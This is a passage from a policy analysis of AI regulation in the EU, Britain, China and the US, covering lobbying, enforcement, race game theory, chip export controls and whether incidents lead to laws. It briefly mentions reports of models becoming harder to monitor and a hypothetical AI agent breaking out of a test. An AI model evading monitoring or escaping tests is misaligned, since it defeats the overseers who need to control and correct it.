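| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

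The companies had asked for a two-year delay to all the rules. They got 12 to 16 months for the high-risk rules and no delay for the rules on general-purpose models. The delay mainly helped banks, manufacturers and other firms that use AI, many of them European, rather than the American developers that Washington was defending. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late, so lobbying was not the only reason for the delay.

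Supporters of a delay also had to hurry, because the high-risk rules would have applied automatically on 2 August if the Parliament and the Council had failed to agree. Deadlock would have kept the stricter law, the opposite of its effect in Congress. This helped anyone who wanted concessions in return for a delay, and may be one reason the package includes a new ban.

### Enforcement since August 2026

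The EU is at step 4 on the scale because the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections, restrict a model's sale and fine its developer. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the office can also evaluate models before release.

So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered safety, security and independent evaluation, and reportedly went to some of the most advanced developers. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

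In November the Commission followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many safety incidents they had had, how these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Three nonprofits and a group of researchers and members of the Parliament urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market if necessary. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

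Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that wants firm enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. The Commission has reasons to be cautious. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said the bloc would pay "a very big price". The AI Office's evaluation unit is also small, with 36 staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A fine on an American frontier developer, or an order to change a model, would be the first good evidence that the EU will use its strongest powers despite pressure from Washington.

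### Britain's summit and institute

Executives had direct access to the British government early on. On 24 May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in Downing Street, where they discussed risks up to and including "existential threats". In March, his government had published a policy paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. Two weeks after the meeting, Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety. It took place at Bletchley Park that November, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks.

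The meeting probably made Sunak take catastrophic risk more seriously, but it cannot have caused the creation of the taskforce that grew into what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The government had announced the taskforce, with £100 million in funding, in April, a month before the meeting. Executives may still have influenced what the taskforce studied.

Sunak did not ask the companies to accept binding rules. A week before the summit, he said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Developers agreed to voluntary government testing of their models, which gave him a visible result without a law and left the companies little reason to oppose him.

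### The bill that never came

Before winning the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules on AI. The new government's first legislative programme said it would seek to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. The article, by a campaigner for legislation, says ministers missed their own target of having a draft ready by the end of 2024. The plan was narrow in scope, covering "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to a government description quoted in evidence to the UK Parliament.

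The narrow bill would have required companies to submit their models to the institute for testing. In June 2025, Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* reported that ministers had postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. That February, Britain, like the United States, had refused to sign the final statement of the Paris AI summit.

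Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, planned a "comprehensive" bill instead and wanted it to cover copyright, which AI developers and musicians including Elton John and Paul McCartney were bitterly disputing. Ministers introduced neither this bill nor the short one on model testing, which would have affected a handful of companies and given far fewer people a reason to fight over it.

Journalists attributed the delay to investment and Washington's preferences, but did not report a specific request from a company. Companies may still have influenced the decision without asking, as Lindblom described, though that is very hard to test without the ministers' papers.

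### Calls for a British law in 2026

On 14 September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator. The committee notes in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that developers work with the institute voluntarily and that regulators cannot test a model before release or stop its release.

The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, also introduced a bill that month, drafted by the nonprofit ControlAI, to ban superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* The two proposals are therefore not fully independent signs of pressure. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government help, and this one was unlikely to get far, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

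The case against new legislation also has serious supporters. The data protection regulator told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation" (Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*). In a June debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), the Conservative peer Lord Harper said that existing regulators should apply principles while weighing their duties on growth and innovation. But both arguments leave open who would stop a dangerous frontier model before release.

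Ministers' language became firmer over the autumn. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his plans included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described the government as unable to agree how far the rules should go.

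Voluntary access also proved fragile that autumn. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from getting frontier models, and that the British institute had since resumed its tests. Ministers could previously argue that a law would put valuable access at risk, but the block showed that Britain could lose that access without passing one.

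On 30 November Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, told MPs that the world was nearing a "tipping point". He cited a letter in which the institute said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). He proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 summit in November 2027, under which developers would report incidents, humans would keep control of AI systems and independent experts would check how companies manage risk (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier.

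The executives probably had a modest influence on this plan. Amodei had published principles for legislation that month, including audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, and Burnham's list partly matches them. But the parliamentary committee had asked for independent oversight in September, and the institute's letter is a more direct reason for the timing. Burnham also left out Amodei's most ambitious idea, managing the pace of development.

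The compact would cover step 3 subjects, but a G20 agreement would probably have only the force of a pledge. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before an AI bill, and his government has no timetable for such a bill (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). He did promise to pass a cyber security bill, which would require hospitals, energy firms and other essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government would learn from these reports about damage to the victims, but the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face began inside a developer's own tests.

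### How China makes binding rules

China regulates AI mostly through its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which issues rules alone or with other ministries. It published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. Its rules for chatbots that imitate people went out for comment on 27 December 2025, as CoinGeek's *China moves to rein in 'anthropomorphic' AI chatbots* reports, and took effect on 15 July 2026. That month, the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* reported that two of the country's largest technology companies were changing their products to comply. By comparison, the EU's AI Act came into force more than three years after it was proposed.

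The chatbot rules, like the generative AI rules of 2023, focus on content, but they also cover effects on users. According to *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026), the draft required content to follow "core socialist values", protected children and elderly people, and made companies remind users to take a break after two hours. A service would need a security assessment once it reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Because the threshold is based on users, not computing power, a developer could train a highly dangerous model for its own use without reaching it.

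Official examples of enforcement follow the same pattern. People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* describes police detaining a man who used AI to invent a story about disciplined officials, and a Shanghai court jailing two developers of an app that produced obscene content. The newspaper also says that a revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, provides for closer monitoring of AI risks. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. The leadership is therefore aware of wider dangers, but it has not yet imposed a detailed duty on frontier developers to address them.

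China still has no general AI law. Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* reported in May 2026 that a vice minister of justice had listed one among the year's priorities. In September the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-point opinion on how judges should handle AI disputes, which Vedomosti's *Пекин приручает ИИ* (2026) calls the country's first comprehensive set of judicial rules on AI. Chinese legislators prefer to write narrow rules first and a general law later, according to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation*. China has few veto points, so the lack of a general law reflects its leaders' priorities more than anyone's ability to block one.

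### Founders and the Chinese leadership

Chinese technology founders have met the country's leaders. In January 2025 Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang. That February Xi Jinping received him and other executives, including Alibaba's Jack Ma and Tencent's Pony Ma. State media published pictures and a summary of Xi's remarks, but outsiders do not know what the founders asked for.

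Jack Ma's earlier experience shows the limits of that access. In October 2020 he publicly criticised financial regulators. Days later they halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he had founded, and in 2021 Alibaba was fined 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. Chinese founders have good reason to object to rules privately, whereas American executives can fund a super PAC or attack a rule on a podcast. Public silence from Chinese companies is therefore not evidence that they accept a rule or lack influence over it.

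The draft and final texts of the rules provide better evidence. The April 2023 draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final rules require them to take effective steps to improve its quality, and exempt systems not offered to the Chinese public. Both changes helped developers, but officials may have wanted them for their own reasons, since the several ministries that signed the final version included those responsible for economic growth and science.

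### The competitiveness argument

Opponents of strict rules in all three places argue that regulation will make their country fall behind. In Europe, they object partly to fixed compliance costs, which weigh more on small developers than on Google. They also argue that without capable developers of its own, Europe will have to use American or Chinese models and will have less say over how they work. The three governments made this argument in their 2023 paper, which said that European companies needed room to carry "our voice and values in the global race of AI".

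People with no company to protect share this concern. In the People's Daily article, Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, says that trying to write perfect rules early in a technology's life could stifle it. Narayan has argued that Britain's dependence on foreign technology is a question of democratic power, because a state that cannot control the systems it relies on cannot give its citizens control over them.

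The strongest reply in the European case is that the Act's heaviest duties apply only to the largest models, most of which are American. The two companies at the centre of the 2023 fight offer mixed evidence. In 2024 Aleph Alpha gave up competing to build the largest models, but none of the Act's duties on models applied yet, so compliance costs cannot have been the direct cause. Mistral signed the code and reached a valuation of €11.7 billion in September 2025. But Cédric O had warned about a stricter text than the one that passed, and Mistral might have grown faster without the Act.

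Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that countries pursuing growth, such as Britain, are unwilling to accept regulatory friction. The EU also wants growth, and delayed its rules for high-risk AI partly for that reason, but it kept its requirements for frontier models.

### Why the EU has a law and Britain does not

| Episode | Effect on policy | Evidence that industry caused it |
|---|---|---|
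| EU rules for general-purpose models, 2023 | Weakened | Good for France, weaker for Germany and Italy |
| EU high-risk rules, 2025–2026 | Delayed by 12 to 16 months | Moderate, because standards were also late |
| UK summit on AI safety, 2023 | Prompted or brought forward | Moderate, based mostly on timing |
| UK frontier AI bill, 2024–2026 | Delayed, with no new date | Weak for direct requests, stronger for fear of losing investment |
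| Chinese generative AI rules, 2023 | Weakened after the draft | Unclear who asked for the changes |

Public opinion does little to explain the difference between the EU and Britain. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, British and German respondents both strongly preferred rules aimed at safety. A survey cited by Mediafax found that 88% of Britons wanted the government to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk.

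Timing explains more of the difference between the EU and Britain. The Commission proposed its Act before Mistral existed and before European governments saw general-purpose models as a race they could lose. By the time the companies organised, the European Parliament already had a position. France, Germany and Italy could bargain over the chapter on general-purpose models, but to avoid it entirely they would have had to block a much larger law. British ministers started from nothing in July 2024 and still had no bill before the UK Parliament when Trump won the US election four months later, so they could drop the plan without a vote.

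The EU's many veto points slowed the AI Act's passage, but they also protect its duties on frontier models, because repealing them would take a Commission proposal and the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council. A British government needs few allies to pass a law, so its own reluctance is enough to explain why Britain has no comparable law. Market size probably matters too, since a developer that refused to comply with EU law would risk losing about 450 million potential customers, compared with fewer than 70 million in Britain.

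A few developments would change these judgements. In the EU, the most serious would be a second omnibus that reopened the chapter on general-purpose models. In Britain, the quickest route to a binding power is an amendment to the cyber security bill. According to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*, Lord Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, has proposed three amendments on statutory powers for the institute. If the government accepted one that let the institute demand access to a model, Britain would have a legal power over frontier developers without waiting for an AI bill or the G20.

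## Rivalry with China and the sale of AI chips

Opponents of strict AI rules in Europe and Britain worry mostly about growth, while those in Washington worry about China. They argue that the first country to build much more capable AI will gain a lasting military and economic advantage. Because rules slow developers down, they say, a country that regulates first would give that advantage to its rival without making the world safer, since the rival would build the same systems anyway. Chatham House thinks the rivalry also rules out an enforceable treaty for now. It argues that China cannot accept outside inspection of its models, and that the United States has no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home.

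### The race as a game

Suppose two countries each decide whether to restrain their developers or let them race. The payoffs below are invented, and the first number in each pair is country A's.

| Choices | If racing is safe | If racing brings both countries an expected cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A races, B restrains | 5, 0 | 2, −3 |
| A restrains, B races | 0, 5 | −3, 2 |
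| Both race | 1, 1 | −2, −2 |

If racing is safe, A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither side can rely on the other's promise to hold back, because each gains by breaking its word.

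The last column adds the expected harm to both countries from a disaster whenever either one races. Racing alone now gives a country 2, which is less than the 3 it gets from joint restraint, so neither country gains by racing while the other restrains. Abraham, Kavner and Moon found a condition of this kind in a 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND. In their paper, restraint becomes stable when the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the gain from moving first, and in the table that harm is 3 and the gain is 2. But joint racing is still stable too, because a country that restrains alone gets −3 instead of −2. Each government will restrain only if it expects the other to, so reliable information about the rival becomes valuable.

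The race argument is strongest against measures that would make a country lose its lead, such as a cap on training. It is weaker against step 3 rules, because an incident report takes a developer little time and the company can keep working during an annual audit. Chinese companies also face an obstacle, since they need a security assessment before they launch a chatbot. Opponents can reply that light rules grow into heavy ones, which was Sacks's objection to voluntary reviews in May.

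### Why a warning disaster might not slow the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result than the RAND paper. His model, first posted in December 2025, starts with the race already under way. Two countries are close to deploying a system worth V to whoever deploys it first. The system is safe with probability π, and if it is not, both countries suffer a loss of D. Deploying it costs I. If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are:

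- for the country that deploys first, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the other country, −(1 − π)D

A country deciding whether to go first compares these two payoffs. The disaster term is the same in both, so subtracting one from the other leaves πV − I, and D drops out. For example, suppose V is 50, π is 0.8 and I is 10:

| | Disaster costs 200 | Disaster costs 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −10 | −50 |
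| Let the rival deploy first | −40 | −80 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 30 | 30 |

Deploying has a negative expected payoff in both columns, but letting the rival deploy is worse by the same amount in each. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", meaning a disaster that frightens governments without destroying them, would not slow the race by itself and could even speed it up. If each country thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, a bigger disaster gives it a stronger reason to deploy first. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds back can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes waiting more attractive.

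The subtraction is correct, so any dispute has to be about the assumptions. The most important assumption is that the rival will deploy if you don't. That leaves out the outcome studied in the RAND paper, where neither government deploys. If an accident persuaded both governments to hold off on deploying, D would count again.

Tan also assumes that both countries suffer equally. This assumption fits human extinction better than a warning disaster, which might do most of its damage in the country whose company caused it. Any cost that falls only on the country that deploys first, including voter anger, still counts against deploying first. Tan leaves unequal losses to future work.

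In his account, a warning raises estimates of D, but a real accident would probably also lower estimates of π. If leaders in the example cut their estimate of π from 0.8 to 0.2, the advantage of deploying first would fall from 30 to 0.

The result also depends on the winner taking nearly all of the prize. By Tan's formula, guaranteeing the loser 44% of the prize in this example would remove the incentive to deploy too early.

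Tan accepts that a disaster could slow the race if it led governments to change the payoffs. He proposes, among other things, making developers deposit money that they would lose if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. This requires someone with authority over all the competitors. Congress has that authority over American companies, but nobody has it over both the United States and China. His model is therefore more useful as an argument for federal rules to slow a race among American developers than as a guide to slowing one between countries.

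Chatham House thinks lasting AI governance may emerge only after a crisis. This is consistent with Tan if the crisis produces a law. Actual incidents are better evidence of whether crises lead to laws than a model is.

### Export controls

Rivalry has also led the US government to restrict its own companies. Since October 2022 it has required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration extended the controls to the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge as a result, according to TRT Global's *Nvidia reia vânzarea cipurilor H20 către China*.

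The scale used for frontier developers does not cover these controls, which limit what a chipmaker may sell abroad but do not require an American AI company to test a model, report an incident or delay a release. They may help American developers by leaving more chips for them to buy. A forecaster who counts export controls as AI safety regulation will therefore overestimate a government's willingness to regulate its own developers. The controls do show that the government will impose large costs on a very valuable company when it expects China to be the loser.

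### Huang's campaign to sell to China

Chip sales are a better test of executives' influence than the disputes over reviewing models, because Nvidia earns money by selling to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the company and the country had the same interests, because Chinese customers who could not buy American chips would buy Chinese ones.

Trump, who became an ally of Huang, said in July 2025 that he had once wanted to break up Nvidia (Mukherjee 2025, *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump*). After the H20 ban, Huang travelled with Trump, testified before Congress and courted officials who favoured trade. He pressed his case in the Oval Office that July, and within days Nvidia said the administration was reversing the ban (Telegraph India, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*).

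Huang had made his aim public, and the meeting came before the decision, which suggests he influenced it. But officials linked the reversal to a deal for Chinese rare-earth magnets, and the two governments had agreed on the outline of such an exchange a month earlier. The timing fits both explanations. Huang's campaign probably helped, but Trump might have allowed the sales without it.

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell a stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia also led a successful effort that year to keep the Gain AI Act out of the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*. The act would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. Its sponsor, the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens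 of lobbyists to fight it. The White House sided with Nvidia, so the victory is weak evidence of what the company could do in Congress without that support.

The H200 decision seems to have produced little trade. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent, but that none had shipped. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China.

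### The scandal and Huang's return

On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. She was a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer that already faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. On 8 November Jensen Huang admitted an affair with her, and he resigned on 12 November after a report of a second affair, with an Nvidia executive. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value in the following days.

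On 17 November Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring Jensen Huang back as CEO, but six days later it reinstated him. Vance had contacted directors, and *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he offered to make officials available to reassure them. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Times Leader) reports that Trump told CNBC his own intervention was "very important". The directors also had a financial reason, since the shares rose more than 31% the day they reinstated him. But the earlier fall in the share price had not changed their minds by 17 November, so White House pressure is probably the main reason they reversed their decision so quickly.

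Trump's administration tightened chip controls despite his support for Huang. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against supplying Chinese companies with computing power through data centres in other countries. On the day Huang returned, the department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them.

Besides lobbying, another possible explanation for the looser policy before then is that Trump relaxed controls partly to keep good relations with Xi. Asked about stricter limits shortly before he flew to China, he said he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there", according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

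Congress questioned Huang twice in early December. House members interviewed him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee held a public hearing two days later. In between, Nvidia's general counsel testified to the House committees, and lawmakers said he had contradicted Huang (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)). Much of what the public has heard about the scandal is still unproven:

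| Claim | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smugglers take computers with Nvidia chips into China | Huang acknowledged it at the Senate hearing |
| Huang had an affair with Alice Huang | He admits it and dates it from late 2024 to early 2026 |
| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | US officials allege it, China denies it, and nobody has proved it publicly |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Under investigation; the company denies wrongdoing |
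| Nvidia knowingly sold restricted chips to smugglers | Huang denies it; the Justice Department has sent subpoenas, but reportedly does not consider Nvidia a target |
| Trump and Vance pressed the board to reinstate Huang | Trump confirms it, and Huang described Vance's call |
| Trump expected something in return | Unproven; Huang says he does not believe it |

The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* reports that Huang said he did not know of any stake Trump held in Nvidia. The company did give $25 million to the White House ballroom project, but the gift doesn't establish a motive. Mint's *Jensen Huang is back at Nvidia as CEO* reports that Trump cited the attorney general's assurance that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. That assurance came before the hearings, and investigators had not finished their work.

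The House Intelligence Committee has asked Huang to testify at a classified hearing on 9 December. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, and the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear.

### Chip limits in the defence bill

Congress may soon add to the controls. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include three chip measures in the must-pass defence bill. Eastland reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed from congressional leaders.

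| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, after talks with allied governments |

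None of the three was law on 4 December. Negotiators still had to release the text, both chambers had to pass it and Trump had to sign it. Details could also change. Three days before Eastland wrote, Lau and colleagues described a version of the AI Overwatch Act with a permanent ban. A ban at the level of the Blackwell might leave the December 2025 decision in place, because the Blackwell is a generation ahead of the H200.

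Support for these limits predated the scandal. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved an earlier AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January. Resistance to the limits, however, probably weakened. In 2025 the White House helped Nvidia remove a milder measure from the defence bill. This time the three measures survived the stage at which an administration usually asks for changes, while Nvidia's chief executive was answering questions about smuggling.

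Nvidia also changed its position. An industry group that includes the company had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software.

The Nvidia case is therefore mixed evidence of executive influence. Huang helped to loosen a binding rule that Trump's own officials had imposed in the name of beating China, which is more than any executive achieved in the fights over model reviews. But he could not protect that gain once Congress and the press were watching. Senators' support for the chip provisions is also poor evidence that they would vote for audits of American AI developers, because a senator can accept every step of the race argument and still support these limits.

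### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have also begun to talk about the dangers they share. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the talks candid and constructive. Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

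The two governments describe the result slightly differently. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes China's foreign ministry on a "China-US AI Dialogue" about risks and benefits. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and says the leaders agreed to use that term. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Neither government has published a definition of an incident, which might include an AI agent breaking into a foreign network or the theft of a model.

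Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and talked for about an hour. The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. On the same day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, while Xi called for the two countries to address its security risks together (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The September agreement had also scheduled a further exchange under the dialogue for November. News reports from Shenzhen covered the leaders' conversation but not a separate meeting of officials, so it is unclear whether the dialogue has started work.

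In the second version of the game, where racing harms both sides, such contacts could help by giving each government a reason to believe that the other will hold back. An incident channel helps only a little with this, because it shares news of accidents but not of what each side is building. According to The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said before the Shenzhen meeting that Trump's confidence in an American lead makes him more willing to talk, but that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

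The chip dispute could also interrupt the talks. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule, and the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. An agreed definition of an incident, or the names of the officials who will respond on the channel, would be better evidence of progress there than another promise to cooperate.

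## Whether AI incidents lead to laws

Supporters of strict AI rules often expect a serious incident to make governments act where argument has not. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that puts a problem on the political agenda. Some disasters have led to major laws within months, while others have led to little more than hearings. Three prominent AI incidents in 2026 drew very different responses from governments.

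### Why a disaster is not enough

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He pictured policymaking as three streams that mostly run independently of one another:

- problems that compete for officials' attention
- proposals that specialists have worked out, often years earlier
- politics, meaning who holds office, what interest groups want and how officials read the public mood

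A disaster can push a problem up the agenda, but officials still need a workable proposal and leaders willing to back it. Occasionally all three are present at once, and people with a proposal have a short "window of opportunity" to get it adopted.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, turned Kingdon's loose idea into a testable definition. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, sets out its conditions. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must cause or reveal possible harm to a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers must learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can know in advance how much attention one will get.

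Many such events change nothing. According to DeLeo and colleagues, a single event seldom creates an opportunity for new policy, and governments tend to act after several have exposed the same problem. Alarm also fades as people realise what a solution would cost. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) found that interest groups often respond to an event by trying to widen or limit attention to the issue. If an AI agent breaks out of a test, for example, campaigners have reason to call it a loss of control, while the developer has reason to blame the test's design.

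### Three disasters that led to laws

| Disaster | Proposal already available | Law signed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, autumn 1937: 107 deaths | Drug bill, first introduced in 1933 | 25 June 1938 | About 8 months |
| Thalidomide: US newspaper story of 15 July 1962 | Drug bill, after hearings that began in 1959 | 10 October 1962 | 87 days |
| Grand Canyon air collision, 30 June 1956: 128 deaths | None until a report in May 1957 | 23 August 1958 | Nearly 26 months |

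In 1933 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended replacing the 1906 drug law, and the resulting bill spent five years in Congress, according to FDA's *Milestones US Food and Drug Law History*. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved a new drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as a liquid that would appeal to children. The company had not tested the mixture, and the law didn't require it to. According to FDA's *Part II*, the public outcry both pushed the bill through and strengthened it. The new law required manufacturers to prove to the FDA that a drug was safe before selling it.

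Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on the drug industry were originally about high prices and misleading advertising. By the summer of 1962 he was losing. Morton Mintz, then a Washington Post reporter, recalled in Nieman Reports that opponents gutted Kefauver's amendments in a secret meeting a few weeks before Mintz's story about Frances Kelsey appeared. Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad.

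Kefauver then reintroduced his bill with provisions that the FDA had written to prevent a similar disaster, and both chambers passed it unanimously, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. The disaster helped the parts of the bill that addressed it, but not the price controls Kefauver had started with, which did not survive (FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*). It led to an American law although nearly all the victims were overseas. The FDA linked 17 births in the United States to the drug.

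The aviation law took longer. President Dwight Eisenhower had appointed an adviser, Edward Curtis, to study the problem four months before the Grand Canyon collision, so the collision did not start the reform. Curtis proposed an independent agency in May 1957, but *Air Law*, a Michigan Law Review article, argues that Congress took notice only after further crashes. Two more collisions, both between military and civilian aircraft, followed in spring 1958. The day after the second, Senator Mike Monroney and Representative Oren Harris introduced a bill to create the agency, according to *Federal Aviation Act (1958)*. Eisenhower endorsed the bill on 13 June and signed it 95 days after the second collision.

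In each case, a detailed proposal existed before the final push for legislation, the victims were easy to identify, and the president supported the law. The sponsors also held influential positions. Harris, who sponsored both the aviation act and the 1962 drug amendments, chaired the House commerce committee. But these cases were chosen because they produced laws, which makes disasters look more effective than they are, so they need to be compared with disasters that didn't lead to laws.

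### Disasters that changed little

In September 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax announced that hackers had stolen personal data on what proved to be about 147 million Americans. Congress held hearings and in 2018 made it free for people to freeze their credit files, but it never passed a general privacy law. Members made many proposals but disagreed about whether a federal law should override state privacy laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. California passed its own privacy law in 2018, which gave its members of Congress a state law to defend against a federal override.

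The Equifax case probably resembles frontier AI more closely than the drug cases do, because supporters of an AI law are also divided over preemption. The harm was similar too, in that very many people lost control of their data but few could trace a particular loss to the breach.

Visible deaths don't guarantee a law. School shootings get a lot of attention but do not often change policy, according to DeLeo and colleagues, because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. By contrast, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

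### What governments did within 90 days in 2026

The table covers the ninety days after the public learned of each incident, which is about as long as Congress took to act after the final collision in 1958 and Mintz's story in 1962. The third column lists what each government did in that time, whether or not the incident caused it.

| Incident and start of the 90 days | Government | Response | Step on the scale |
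|---|---|---|---|
| Preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, spring | United States | Order on voluntary review, 2 June | 1 |
| | United States | Export-control letter to Anthropic, 12 June, lifted on 30 June | A single act at step 4 |
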